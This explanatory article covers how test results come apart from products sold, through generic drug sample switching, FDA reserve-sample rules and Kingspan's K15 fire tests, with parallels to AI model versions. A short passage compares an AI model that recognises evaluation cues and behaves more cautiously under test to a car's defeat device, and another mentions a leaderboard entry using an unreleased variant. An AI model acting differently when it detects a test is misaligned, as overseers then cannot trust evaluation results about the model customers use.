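# Certifying one version and selling another: test samples, changed products and AI model variants

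## What a test result covers, and how the tested and sold versions come apart

In product certification, an independent body checks a product against stated requirements and issues a document confirming that the product meets them. Governments require certification or official approval for many goods that can injure people, such as cars, medicines and building materials. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models similarly publish scores on standard sets of questions (benchmarks) and the results of safety tests. In all these fields, testers examine one or a few items and customers use others, so the results are useful to customers only to the extent that their items match the tested ones. Since the 1980s, companies have sold generic drugs, insulation boards, cars, engines and AI models that differed from the versions tested. Some of these mismatches were fraud, and others came from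 poor record-keeping. A few companies disclosed the difference, though not always prominently.

### From test sample to certificate

A laboratory's test report covers only the test sample, which is the physical item or software copy that the tester examined. Germany's federal institute for materials testing, BAM, adds in *What is the difference between certificate, approval, and test report?* (2021) that only the customer who orders the report decides what the laboratory tests and how. International rules require each report to include a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. One laboratory left the statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. European Accreditation answered in *42.1 Question on Reporting* that every report must include the statement, even if the customer has agreed in writing to omit it.

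A draft guide to certification schemes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) distinguishes a laboratory's test report, which covers only the items tested, from a certificate, which can cover a whole product line. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier judges whether the sampling and testing were good enough to support a conclusion about units that nobody tested. ISO lists a later version of the draft as awaiting approval.

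The certificate scope is the product, version, configuration and uses to which a certificate says it applies. Under the international requirements for certifiers, which the US Department of Agriculture reproduces in USDA's *ISO 17065 Program Checklist* (2019), the certifier must make the scope identifiable from the certification documents, and the client must keep its claims within it. (Those requirements are under revision: the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on a final draft until 28 October 2026.)

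Certification schemes differ in how much they guarantee about later production. In the simplest one, which ISO labels type 1a, the certifier tests one or more samples and certifies the product type, but the certificate does not cover units the factory makes afterwards. The manufacturer may declare that those units conform. More demanding schemes add surveillance, which means repeated checks while the certificate is valid. Testing samples from the open market shows what customers receive, including any damage in distribution, but by then any fault has already reached buyers. Testing samples from the factory gives the manufacturer a chance to correct faults before wide sale, but does not show what happens to the goods afterwards. The type 5 scheme combines product samples with checks on the production process, the management system or both. European Accreditation ruled in *Question 39.6 Evidence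 before certification decision* (2020) that a product test alone is never enough for a type 5 certificate, even when the certifier already knows the product.

### Type approval, production checks and changes

Type approval is official permission to sell a whole series of products, granted after testing one or a few examples. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), for example, a car manufacturer submits a folder of information describing the vehicle type, and a technical service working for the approval authority tests vehicles that must be "representative of the type to be approved". Each car then comes with a certificate of conformity, in which the manufacturer, not the authority, certifies that the car matches the approved type.

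Conformity of production (CoP) is the set of checks that manufactured units match the approved example. The European Union requires the approval authority to check or test samples from the manufacturer's premises, at least once every three years where no other rule sets the frequency. If production no longer matches the approved type, the authority must either make sure the manufacturer corrects it or withdraw the approval. In *What is CoP?*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers for a control plan, a dated document that sets out which tests and inspections they carry out during production, how often, who performs them and what counts as a pass.

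Change notification is a duty to tell the certifier when a certified product changes. A car maker in the EU must report "without delay" any change in the particulars recorded in the approval file. The authority then decides whether to amend the approval, with or without new tests, or to require a new one. Private certification contracts contain a similar clause, and USDA's examples of what the client must report include modifications to the product or the production method.

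Both duties rely on the manufacturer to report changes. The European duty also covers only changes to recorded particulars, so if the original description omits a feature, the manufacturer can change that feature years later without having to report it.

### Four ways the versions separate

A manufacturer can make a sample specially for the test, and often has to, because a firm that builds only to order has no stock from which a tester could choose. Such a sample may be better than anything customers will receive. *Sampling in AVCP systems 1 and 1+* (2018), from GNB-CPR, the group that coordinates the EU's certifiers of construction products, describes sampling as "the only link between the testing and the continuous production". GNB-CPR tells certifiers to establish that the design and raw materials of a made-to-order sample match normal production. They should then identify each stage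 of manufacture that could affect the result, and verify that the way it is controlled will not make the sample perform better than usual. Before a fire test, for instance, the certifier should check that the manufacturer has not kept the organic content, which burns, below its normal level. Even without any deceit, engineers may build a prototype with more care than the production line later manages, and the manufacturer may label it as a prototype and hand over full records of how it was made, as GNB-CPR recommends.

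The product can also change after the test. Kingspan, for example, sold its K15 insulation board for years on a fire test of an earlier formulation, as a later section describes. This kind of mismatch can arise from carelessness alone, as when a purchasing department switches supplier and nobody tells the colleagues who manage the approval. VCA lists change control that "does not consider Type Approval" among the common problems that delay clearance. When a manufacturer reports the change and the certifier decides that the old result still holds, the two versions differ with the certifier's knowledge and agreement.

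An incomplete description is harder to spot, because the tested item may be genuine. Many tests examine an arrangement, such as a wall panel with its fixings and the cavity behind it, or an AI model with a set of tools and a limit on attempts. If the report omits an element the result depended on, buyers will assemble the arrangement without it. A company may conceal the element, or an engineer may think it too minor to record. A certificate can instead state openly that its scope is restricted. When regulators can verify a vehicle component only in combination with other parts, the European Union requires the component's approval certificate to specify the restrictions on use and any special conditions for fitting.

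Finally, a company can submit a different variant under the same name. One name commonly covers a family of variants, and European law allows for this in vehicles, where a "type of vehicle" may contain several variants and versions. This becomes a problem when the tested variant is not the one on sale. In 2025, for example, Meta's Llama 4 gained a leaderboard position through a chat variant that the company had not released. A company may choose its best variant on purpose, an employee may send the wrong file, or a footnote may identify the variant correctly while the headline uses the family name. ISO advises that a certificate should unambiguously identify the object it certifies. Under the rules that USDA reproduces, a certifier can remove a nonconforming variant from the certification's scope and leave the others certified.

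Intent matters for blame and penalties, but neither intent nor disclosure changes how the sold version performs. Disclosure lets readers see that the result belongs to a different version, if they find the note.

### Defeat devices and test recognition

In all four cases there are two versions, and only one of them was tested. A defeat device, by contrast, works within a single version. RDW's *Light-Duty Vehicles*, from the Dutch vehicle authority, quotes the EU definition for cars, which describes an element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls operate, and so makes them less effective in conditions expected in normal driving. The tested car and the customer's car may be identical, including their software, and both pollute more on the road than in the laboratory.

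Putting a customer's car through the official test shows whether the manufacturer specially prepared the test car or used a defeat device. If the test car was specially prepared, the customer's car will do worse, but a car with a defeat device will pass again. Production checks that repeat the official test can therefore expose a special sample but miss a defeat device.

European Union law addresses the two problems in separate articles. One requires test vehicles to be representative. The other forbids manufacturers to design in "strategies or other means" that alter performance during tests so that the vehicle fails the rules in normal operation. To address the second problem, authorities may inspect the vehicle's software, and in production checks they must set test values at random wherever the procedure allows a range. Even so, in *Defeat device testing in the EU*, the International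 Council on Clean Transportation calls it "really difficult" to determine conclusively whether a car has such a device.

An AI model that detects a test resembles the car with a defeat device. The model may pick up cues in a prompt that are typical of evaluations and respond more cautiously than it would to a customer, although its files and settings are the same in both situations. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. The remedy for the four kinds of mismatch is version binding, meaning any control that ties a test result to one identified version and shows whether the product in use is that version. Version binding does not protect against this behaviour, because the customer is using the same version that was tested. If a company instead recognises the evaluator's account and answers it from a different model, version binding can in principle detect the switch,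 because there are two versions.

### What a clean test proves about another version

A product can go through 300 independent trials without a failure and still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is about 4.9% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher. After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

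In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medical researchers use the rule to cap the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons a 1983 paper on the rule by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and it applies to product variants in the same way. If a tester runs 300 trials without a failure, spread evenly over three variants, each variant has only 100 trials and a bound of about 3%, unless there is reason to treat the variants as alike.

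Now suppose that customers receive a version which the tester never saw. Its failure rate equals the tested version's rate plus the difference between the two. If D is the largest amount by which the sold version's rate could exceed the tested version's, then

failure rate of the sold version ≤ 1% + D.

If an engineer can show that a change adds at most half a percentage point to the failure rate, the bound for the sold version is 1.5%. If D is 2 points, the bound is 3%, and further testing of the old version helps little: 3,000 trials without a failure lower the old version's bound to 0.1%, but the sold version's bound is still 2.1%. If nobody knows D, the test gives no bound for the sold version, which might fail every time.

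Knowledge of D has to come from outside the original test, either from an understanding of the product (repainting a brake housing is unlikely to lengthen the stopping distance) or from a comparison of both versions. The sample can also be chosen so that the versions sold can only perform as well or better. GNB-CPR notes that a manufacturer may engineer a sample as a "worst case", representing the most critical members of a product family. If the choice is right, D is zero or less, and the 1% bound applies to the whole family. It is often simplest to run the 300 trials on the version that customers will get.

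This arithmetic assumes that an item fails in use as often as it does under test. A defeat device makes that assumption false even when D is zero.

### What "version" means for an AI product

A version of an insulation board is roughly a recipe and a production process. An AI product has more parts, and an operator can change most of them without changing the name customers see.

- Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds; a saved copy of them at one moment in training is a checkpoint.
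- The system prompt is a text that the operator places before the user's conversation to give the model its role, instructions and limits.
- Safeguards are the filters and monitors around the model, such as a second model that blocks dangerous requests before the main one answers.
- Tools are the programs that the model can operate, for example a web search, a code interpreter or a company's database.
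- Precision is the amount of detail with which the computer stores each weight; lowering it to make the model cheaper to run is quantization, and the rounding can alter some answers.
- Settings are the values that the operator or user chooses for a run, such as how long the model may reason and how much randomness enters its choice of words.

Together these parts make up the deployed configuration, and a change in any of them can contribute to D. A model that refuses every dangerous request when tested with its safeguards on may comply with some of them when another company runs the same weights without those safeguards. A test of the weights alone may overstate the danger of the finished service, or understate it if the service adds tools that the tester did not have.

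Software differs from manufactured goods in two ways. Copies of a weights file are identical, whereas two boards from the same line always differ a little, so a tester who has the right file need not worry about variation between copies. But an operator can also replace a system prompt or a filter for every customer at once, within minutes and without any retooling that an outsider might notice. A car authority's inspection every three years suits a product that changes only as fast as a factory can change it, but an AI service could go through dozens of configurations between two inspections.

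## 1986 to 1993: generic drug makers submit the brand-name drug for testing

In the 1980s two American makers of generic drugs, Bolar Pharmaceutical and Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, won approval for a blood pressure medicine by submitting a competitor's product for testing. Each company disguised the brand-name drug as its own and sent it to an outside laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later required whoever runs such a test to keep part of the supply, so that FDA inspectors can check what the volunteers took.

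### What a bioequivalence test measures

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, but its maker may use different binders, fillers and lubricants, which can change how much of the drug reaches the blood and how fast. Instead of repeating the brand's clinical trials, the maker has to show that the two products are bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the active ingredient from each at about the same rate. In a typical study of a tablet or capsule, healthy volunteers take the generic on one day and the brand on another, and a laboratory measures the drug in blood samples drawn over the following hours. The peak concentration indicates how fast the drug was absorbed, and the area under the concentration curve indicates how much. Statisticians then check whether the difference between the products is within set limits.

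FDA explained in the Federal Register (2009), the US government's official journal, that a generic may not work as well as the brand if patients absorb too little of the drug, and may be less safe if they absorb too much. A study can also fail only because it had too few volunteers for the variation within each person. According to FDA's *Field Reporting Requirements*, written for its inspectors, the agency normally bases approval of a generic on the results of such studies.

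A company that submits the brand-name drug as its own is comparing the brand with itself, so the study should pass unless chance variation makes it fail. Companies may have been strongly tempted to do this with Dyazide, SmithKline's capsule of triamterene and hydrochlorothiazide. *A new antihypertensive agent*, a paper on a rival product, describes the absorption of both ingredients from Dyazide as markedly reduced. A generic had to match that weak absorption, and one that was absorbed better could have failed the comparison.

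### From the 1986 study to the switched samples

In an earlier case, in 1982, staff at PharmaKinetics Laboratories, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, looked at four batches of tablets that Bolar had sent as its own and suspected that they were the brand-name psychiatric drug Mellaril. The laboratory refused to test them and told Bolar, which then supplied tablets that appeared to be its own, and the study went ahead. FDA found the laboratory's letter about the tablets only in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989), and an agency spokesman said that the generic version of Mellaril on the market was "the real thing". A House of Representatives subcommittee investigating the industry later called it regrettable that PharmaKinetics had given Bolar another chance, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported.

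In late 1986, PharmaKinetics tested what Bolar presented as its generic version of Dyazide, and FDA approved the generic in August 1987. Prosecutors later presented evidence that the tested capsules had contained the ingredients of the brand-name product and that nobody at the laboratory had known. Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics former chief scientist Perkal pleads guilty* summarises a court statement of facts that gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

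On 23 June 1989 Mark Perkal, the laboratory's chief scientist, heard that Vitarine had substituted Dyazide for its own drug in another PharmaKinetics study. He examined the capsules left from Bolar's study and saw that their colour was closer to SmithKline's product than to Bolar's. The laboratory's chief executive telephoned Bolar on 26 June, and two Bolar officials came to Baltimore the next day. They told Perkal about the substitution and asked him to let them replace the retained capsules with Bolar capsules before FDA collected the samples.

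Perkal refused repeatedly. The officials threatened to withhold payment for finished work and withdraw future business, and said that if Bolar went down, they would make sure PharmaKinetics did too. Perkal then flew with them to New York to consult his rabbi, who advised him to keep his part to a minimum if he allowed the switch. One official exchanged the capsules on 28 June, and FDA investigators collected them on 30 June. Perkal wrote a memorandum that misrepresented his contacts with Bolar and later reached FDA, the House subcommittee and a grand jury.

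After the exchange, the capsules at the laboratory matched the ones in pharmacies, as they would have if Bolar had submitted its own drug in 1986, so an inspector who compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

Other surviving evidence included PharmaKinetics memos from June, which described the test sample as "darker yellow" than other Bolar samples, though not as dark as Dyazide. The colour was a reason to suspect that Bolar had submitted Dyazide, but it could hardly prove it. When the subcommittee told FDA about the memos on 1 August, Bolar insisted that it had not disguised Dyazide as its own product, according to Pink Sheet's *SmithKline attacks generic substitution for Dyazide*.

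Bolar's paperwork also had gaps. In November 1989 FDA moved to withdraw the approval, and Pink Sheet listed its reasons. According to Bolar's own records, the raw materials for the batch arrived after Bolar supposedly used them. Employees had filled in part of the typed batch record later and backdated it. FDA could not establish whether PharmaKinetics had tested that batch, and it concluded that without reliable data there was no substantial evidence that the drug was effective. Because D was unknown, the 1986 study put no limit on how badly Bolar's own capsules might perform. By then, Bolar had started a new study at the University of California, San Francisco, hoping to submit the results before it lost the approval.

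### Sales, guilty pleas and other firms

Prosecutors put sales of Bolar's generic Dyazide at $140 million between its approval and withdrawal. The Roanoke Times' *Drug firm said to give FDA false test product* (1991) dates the withdrawal to January 1990, while Pink Sheet dates the recall to February. According to Pink Sheet, SmithKline's American sales of Dyazide fell from $320 million in 1987 to $153 million in 1988, after the generics arrived, then rose to $186 million in 1989 as the scandal began to unfold. SmithKline sued both generic makers.

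In 1991 Bolar pleaded guilty to 21 violations, paid $10 million in fines and agreed to withdraw virtually all its approved generics. A fine for attempted price-fixing and a civil settlement over untested drugs brought the total to $13.7 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals pays U.S. $2.7 million to resolve liability* (1996), which uses Bolar's later name. The total was about a tenth of what Bolar's generic Dyazide alone had brought in. Investigators also found that Bolar kept a second set of records, known as "coversheets", to hide from FDA inspectors that it was not following approved formulas. Its products could therefore differ from the approved ones even when the original testing had been done honestly.

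Bolar's former executive vice-president, Jack Rivers, admitted substituting Dyazide in the study, and his guilty plea to obstruction covered the exchange of the retained capsules. He also admitted inventing data for a test of how quickly a generic antibiotic dissolves. Pink Sheet's *Bolar former exec VP Rivers faces possible $1 mil. fine* adds that Vitarine pleaded guilty to four counts of shipping adulterated drugs, for which a judge fined it $2 million. Its former head of research, Steven Colton, received 27 months in prison for offences that included substituting six brand-name drugs. PharmaKinetics paid $200,000 for obstruction. Perkal received four months of home detention, two years' probation and a $10,000 fine, according to Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics exec Perkal sentenced to four months home detention*.

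The evidence of substitution was less clear at American Therapeutics, where FDA investigators found test capsules bearing another manufacturer's marks. The firm's lawyer suspected that it had run short of empty capsules and filled some belonging to Squibb, for which it also did contract work. The product never reached the market. Pink Sheet's *Superpharm bio sample switch alleged* reported that by September 1989 five companies were publicly suspected of switching test samples, and FDA had confirmed it at two of them. Vitarine had itself told FDA of five substitutions, but it had marketed only one of those drugs, its generic Dyazide.

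Par Pharmaceutical also switched samples, but it did so during an inspection. In July 1989 an FDA investigator asked for tablets left from the study of its generic Maxzide, another blood pressure drug, and an executive provided tablets from current production instead. John Dingell, who chaired the House subcommittee, thought the tested tablets had probably been the brand-name drug in disguise. Pink Sheet's *Par's generic version of Maxzide recalled July 24 due to sample switch* reports that FDA suggested Par may have been hiding a missing ingredient, sodium bicarbonate.

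### How the reserve sample rules work

FDA issued an interim rule on 8 November 1990 that took effect the same day. Pink Sheet's *Bioequivalence samples must be retained for at least five years* (1990) noted that the rule came less than two weeks after confirmation that Bolar's test samples were Dyazide. FDA issued the final rule in April 1993. Both rules require a reserve sample (part of the tested batch, kept for later examination) of the applicant's drug and normally also of the brand-name drug it is compared with. The regulations are sections 320.38 and 320.63 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

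Whoever performs the study must keep the samples. If a company, which the rules call the sponsor, hires a laboratory, the laboratory keeps them and may not send them back to the sponsor. FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) explains that the agency had found several sponsors' studies in which the supposed generic was the brand-name drug in disguise, and that it wanted to prevent sponsors from substituting or altering samples before inspectors saw them. A laboratory without suitable storage may hire an independent third party to store the samples, and a laboratory that goes out of business must transfer them to one. But a sponsor that runs its own study keeps its own samples.

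The sponsor also may not set the reserve aside before shipping. Otherwise it could send brand-name capsules for the volunteers and its own capsules for storage, and a later analysis of the reserve would find only the generic drug. Under the rule, the sponsor sends one supply and the laboratory chooses at random which containers to keep. Suppose a cheating sponsor sends 20 identical-looking bottles, ten of each drug, and the laboratory draws ten for the volunteers. Only one of the 184,756 possible draws gives the volunteers all the brand-name bottles and leaves all the generic ones in storage.

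The laboratory keeps the reserve in the sponsor's original container, because the packaging is evidence of what the laboratory received. If the sponsor sends one large bottle, the laboratory takes out what the study needs and keeps the rest in the bottle. For blinded studies, where the labels do not reveal who gets which drug, the sponsor must supply extra labelled sets and a sealed code that FDA can open.

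The quantity must be enough for FDA to perform all the release tests in the application five times over. These are the checks that a batch must pass before the manufacturer ships it. FDA chose this amount because every company could calculate it, and does not plan to run those tests on the reserve. It uses the samples mainly for chemical and physical examination, with enough left over to repeat the bioequivalence study if necessary. The samples must remain available for at least five years after approval, or after the study if FDA does not approve the drug. If the applicant or laboratory refuses to hand them over, FDA may reject the application or withdraw an existing approval.

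The exchange at PharmaKinetics could still have happened under these rules. The laboratory already held the samples, and Bolar got to them by threatening the person in charge. In 1990 FDA had asked whether to require a sample custodian and tamper-proof seals. The final rule requires neither, only a segregated storage area with access limited to authorised staff. FDA inspectors ordinarily take samples during an inspection before approval, which offers better protection. Bolar's capsules stayed at the laboratory for more than two years after the study. If inspectors had collected them before the approval in August 1987, FDA would have had them almost two years before anybody tried to exchange them.

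### Industry's objections

FDA received 27 comments on the interim rule, from drug makers, testing laboratories and others. Several were about who should keep the samples. One argued that the applicant should, since it makes the drug, and another wanted companies to be allowed to store samples on their own premises. FDA refused both because a sponsor that kept the samples would again be able to substitute them. Another objection was that some universities, hospitals and clinics lacked space. FDA answered that they could use outside storage and that hospitals might use their pharmacies.

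Many commenters thought five years was too long to keep reserve samples. They pointed out that for a generic, the period could run six to eight years from the date of the study, by which time the drug might have deteriorated. FDA agreed that an old sample might no longer have its original strength or purity, but said chemists could still identify it from its fillers, binders or tracer ingredients, which generally differ between a generic and the brand. After expiry, a reserve sample can therefore show which product the laboratory had, but may no longer show how that product performed when new.

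Companies also called the quantity excessive and costly. FDA estimated the total cost at about $100,000 a year for 360 applications, or less than $300 each. Most of that was for buying extra brand-name medicine. The agency kept the quantity unchanged and declined to grant waivers for expensive drugs.

FDA accepted a commenter's objection to the written assurance that accompanies samples when a laboratory releases them. The commenter noted that the person signing it years later might have no first-hand knowledge of the samples and could face criminal liability for a false statement. FDA changed the wording so that the signer vouches only to the best of their "knowledge and belief". This is fair to an honest employee, but it means that the assurance may be based only on the laboratory's records.

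### Smaller samples and familiar violations

The old quantity could mean keeping 300 tablets or capsules of each product. Oakes (2020), in *FDA trims reserve testing quantity requirements*, reports that FDA stopped enforcing it for many common products if a company kept 30 single-dose units of each from every shipment. In March 2024 the agency reduced the amount further. For studies in people, it now generally accepts 30 single-dose units or three multi-dose units of each product in total across all testing sites, with at least one unit in its original container from each shipment. FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) attributes the cut to more sensitive test methods that destroy less of the sample. The regulation itself still requires the fivefold quantity.

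A large study may still have to keep more. If ten sites each receive five shipments of a multi-dose product, they should keep at least 50 units of each treatment in total, because a sample from one shipment does not show what was in the next.

Keeping reserve samples at the testing site has proved harder than setting aside enough of them. FDA inspectors frequently find none there, in many cases because the site has returned them to the sponsor. Some sponsors, or the firms that manage sites for them, tell the site which numbered containers to keep, sometimes through the software that assigns treatments to patients. This defeats random selection, which the 1993 rule was meant to protect. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics do not realise that the rule applies to them. FDA warns that it may exclude data from a site that kept no reserve samples, which could leave the study too small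 and force the company to repeat it.

### The 2009 rule on unreported studies

FDA cannot detect an unreported study by checking reserve samples. Suppose a formulation lies outside the limits but has a 5% chance of passing any one study by luck. If the company runs five studies, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The company could submit a passing study with genuine reserve samples and leave out the failures. Before 2009, generic applicants generally did not submit their failed studies, and FDA usually did not know about them.

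Since July 2009, applicants have had to submit full reports of the studies they rely on and at least a summary of every other bioequivalence study on the same formulation. FDA treats versions with minor differences in composition or manufacture as the same formulation if they are similar enough to be relevant to its decision, so a company cannot leave out a failed study by making a trivial change to the drug and calling it a new product.

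Most commenters supported the proposal, though some feared that the extra material would slow reviews. FDA replied that it had limited the requirement to studies of the same formulation partly for that reason. One commenter said the agency should instead improve its general knowledge of bioequivalence through meetings with industry. FDA answered in the Federal Register that the main purpose was to judge the individual product, since a failed study might change its decision. The agency knew of no harm to public health from the earlier practice. The rule still depends on applicants to disclose their studies, but FDA can now refuse to accept an application for review if it omits one.

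### Comparing the reserve with the drug on sale

A reserve sample, like a stored copy of an AI model's tested weights, shows what the tester had, but somebody must still compare it with what customers receive. FDA's standard examination checks whether the supposed generic is really the brand-name drug, as in Bolar's fraud. A generic can pass that check and change afterwards. For example, Pharmaceutical Basics sold a generic version of Megace that turned out in December 1989 not to be equivalent to the brand, apparently because the company had made it with raw material from a different source than the tested batch. Investigators had not accused the company of falsifying that application. Reserve samples from its study would have been genuine, and only a comparison with later batches could have revealed the change.

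In 1993 FDA planned to photograph each strength of every tablet or capsule it examined, recording shape, colour and markings, so that it could compare later batches. But a photograph will not show that a company has changed its supplier of raw material. Inspectors cannot rely on company records alone either. Paul Vogel, who led FDA's compliance work on generics, warned the House subcommittee in 1990 that an audit of falsified files may only confirm that "false records corroborate each other". Chemical analysis of both products is more reliable, but when FDA issued the interim rule, it said limited resources might restrict how many reserve samples it could collect and test.

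## 2005 to 2024: insulation sold on fire tests of another formulation

For years Kingspan Insulation sold its K15 foam board for use on tall buildings by relying on a fire test of an earlier formulation. A competitor, Celotex, tested the foam it sold, but the test wall contained extra fire-resistant boards that Celotex left out of its drawings and brochures. Both companies' insulation was on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, when a fire killed 72 people there in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a public inquiry, obtained the companies' internal emails and questioned their staff, and its *Phase 2 Report* (2024) traces how each mismatch arose.

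### A test of a whole wall

Approved Document B, the government's fire safety guidance for England, restricted the insulation that designers could use on buildings more than 18 metres high. They could use a material of "limited combustibility", a category that excludes plastic foams. From the 2006 edition, they could instead use combustible insulation as part of a complete wall system that had met set criteria in a large-scale fire test.

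The British Standard BS 8414 describes how to run that test. Technicians build a section of outer wall several metres high, with its insulation, fixings, fire barriers and outer panels, and light a fire at the bottom. Part 1 covers walls backed by masonry, and Part 2 covers steel frames. The pass criteria are in a separate document, BR 135, from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which also ran the tests described here. A wall passes only if the temperature at sensors high on it stays below 600°C for a set period and flames do not rise over the top of the rig.

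A BS 8414 result applies to the whole system, so no insulation board can pass by itself, although both companies advertised their boards as if they could. The same foam can do well behind one panel and badly behind another. A cladding firm, Sotech, told Celotex in 2013 that aluminium panels had melted in its tests and let fire into the cavity where the insulation sits. Celotex then estimated that the same foam had a less than 50% chance of passing with a common aluminium composite panel and improved fire barriers, an 80% chance with a panel that hardly burns, and a 90% chance with cement board.

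Even for an identical wall, a single pass is weak statistical evidence, because a wall that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5% chance of passing any one test. So fire engineers have to rely on their knowledge of how the materials burn, which helps little if somebody has changed the materials.

### The 2005 pass and the new foam

Kingspan began making K15 in Herefordshire in November 2002. The board was phenolic foam, expanded with pentane gas, between two sheets of unperforated foil. On 31 May 2005 BRE tested it in a masonry-backed wall behind cement-based boards, and the wall appeared to meet the criteria. Nobody would have used these cement-based boards on the outside of a real building. Kingspan had chosen them to represent any non-combustible panel, hoping BRE would write a report extending the result to other walls.

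The inquiry thought it more likely than not that BRE staff had encouraged this hope, though BRE's Sarah Colwell denied giving such advice. BRE never wrote the report. In January 2008 Ivor Meredith, the Kingspan project leader who had arranged the test, told his managers BRE was adamant that "approval only applies to what is tested".

By then Kingspan was selling a different board. It had bought a Dutch company in 2003 and adopted new production methods to make the foam insulate better and to produce it faster. The new version used a mixture of pentane and isopropyl chloride to expand the foam, and its foil had small perforations. Malcolm Rochefort, the technical director, said that customers were receiving it by September 2006, while two colleagues thought that the old version had continued until about August 2007. Kingspan called the two versions "old technology" and "new technology" K15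 internally, but sold both as K15 and did not tell customers that the board had changed.

Lamtec, which made the foil, had warned Kingspan's technical manager, Philip Heath, about the perforations on 7 July 2005, five weeks after the successful test. It wrote that fire performance would be significantly different because gases from the burning foam could escape through the holes and ignite. Rochefort told the inquiry that he had not thought the perforations significant, since they took up less than 0.5% of the board's surface and the foam was chemically similar. The small area does not answer Lamtec's warning about escaping gas. Experiments for the inquiry by Luke Bisby, a fire engineer, later tended to support the view that the holes made K15 burn more readily.

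Rochefort had revised Kingspan's product development system so that the change of technology would include fire testing, and Heath was responsible for that part. Heath signed it off in February 2008, some 17 months after the date Rochefort gave for the new board going on sale. He and Meredith explained that even then his signature meant only that the work was "in hand".

In April 2008 Meredith reported the results of small calorimeter tests, which measure the heat a burning sample gives off. The new K15 ignited sooner than the old and produced twice as much heat. After that, Kingspan had no good reason to assume that the 2005 result still held, although the tests could not show how often a wall would fail.

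Kingspan also advertised K15 as "Class 0", a British rating for how a product's surface reacts to fire. It tested only the foil for this rating, attached to a backing that does not burn. A consultant at the testing firm Exova apparently accepted that the guidance could be read to allow this, but advised Kingspan to test the whole board before claiming the rating, because the foam would probably affect the foil. One Kingspan employee called this "a bit of a cheat". The company defended it as a literal reading of the guidance. The inquiry found it contrary to the test standard, and noted that the new board never earned the rating before the Grenfell fire.

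### Four failures and the same sales message

The inquiry describes nine large-scale tests of walls containing some form of K15. Before 2015, the only tests that met the criteria used a version of K15 that Kingspan no longer made or had never sold.

| Date of test | K15 in the test sample | Backing | BR 135 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2005 | Old technology | Masonry | Met |
| 20 December 2007 | New technology | Steel frame | Not met |
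| 9 April 2008 | New technology | Steel frame | Not met |
| 24 April 2008 | New technology | Steel frame | Not met |
| 6 June 2008 | New technology | Steel frame | Not met |
| 7 January 2014 | Uncertain | Steel frame | Not met |
| 19 March 2014 | Trial version | Steel frame | Not met |
| 7 July 2014 | Another trial version | Steel frame | Met |
| 23 March 2015 | New technology | Steel frame | Met |

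BRE stopped the December 2007 test early for fear that the laboratory would catch fire. Meredith, who was not there, wrote a report for his managers that called the test a "raging inferno" and said the new K15 was burning "on its own steam". He also recorded official and unofficial comments from BRE. Officially, the system had failed and nobody could attribute the failure to one component. Unofficially, the foam had gone on burning after the flame source was out, and BRE did not remember K15 behaving like that before. BRE's witnesses denied giving official and unofficial versions. The inquiry accepted Meredith's account and concluded that the comments came from Philip Clark, who managed BRE's fire-test hall.

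Heath and Rochefort defended not suspending sales by arguing, much like BRE's official comment, that BS 8414 tests a whole system, so another component might have caused the failures. The argument has some merit, because the walls tested in 2007 and 2008 had steel frames and either aluminium or rendered panels, and so differed from the 2005 wall in more than the foam. But the same reasoning would mean that the 2005 success was no evidence about K15 either, and Kingspan was using that success to sell K15. In private, Kingspan's staff did blame the foam. In July 2008 Meredith wrote to Heath that Kingspan was trying to understand why the old technology worked and the new did not.

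A sister company, Kingspan Off-Site, had sponsored two of the failed tests and saw K15 burn for more than half an hour after the ignition source had gone. It asked whether this was normal. Nobody had told Off-Site or the other two sponsors that the 2005 wall contained the old formulation. On 9 June Rochefort had written that "we can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test". Three weeks later he wrote a reply to Off-Site with Meredith and Heath, who told a colleague, "I'm spinning so much I'm dizzy." The reply expressed surprise at the result and suggested that details of the rig might have caused it.

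Kingspan kept using the 2005 result in its brochures and letters. In a January 2006 flyer, it claimed that K15 was "awarded certification to BS 8414-1", although the standard is a test method and offers no certification. BRE complained and Kingspan removed the word, but kept the claim that K15 as a product was acceptable above 18 metres. It was reluctant to send customers the test report, and some accepted its assurances without seeing it. Wintech, a facade consultancy, began asking in 2006 how a test on masonry could apply to steel frames. Heath forwarded one exchange about Wintech's questions to a friend and added, "imagine a fire running up this tower".

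### Why certification missed the change

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, issued its first certificate for K15 on 27 October 2008. Its contract required Kingspan to report any change to the product and any new information about its suitability. Kingspan did not tell the BBA that the foam in the 2005 test was obsolete, or that four walls containing the new foam had failed. Heath and a colleague, Gareth Mills, said they had thought the BBA knew about the new foam from its audits. The inquiry found this hard to believe, because K15 had no BBA certificate when the foam changed, so no audit could have recorded the change.

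The order of events also made the change hard to find later. BBA treated the original test data as representative for as long as the formulation stayed the same from certification onwards, according to John Albon, its former head of approvals. The factory was already making the new board at certification in 2008, so an auditor who compared later production with that year's could have found no difference. Only a comparison with the board tested in 2005 would have revealed the change, and BBA did not make one. It also did not carry out an initial site assessment for K15, apparently because other Kingspan products already had certificates and BBA was satisfied with the company's quality standards.

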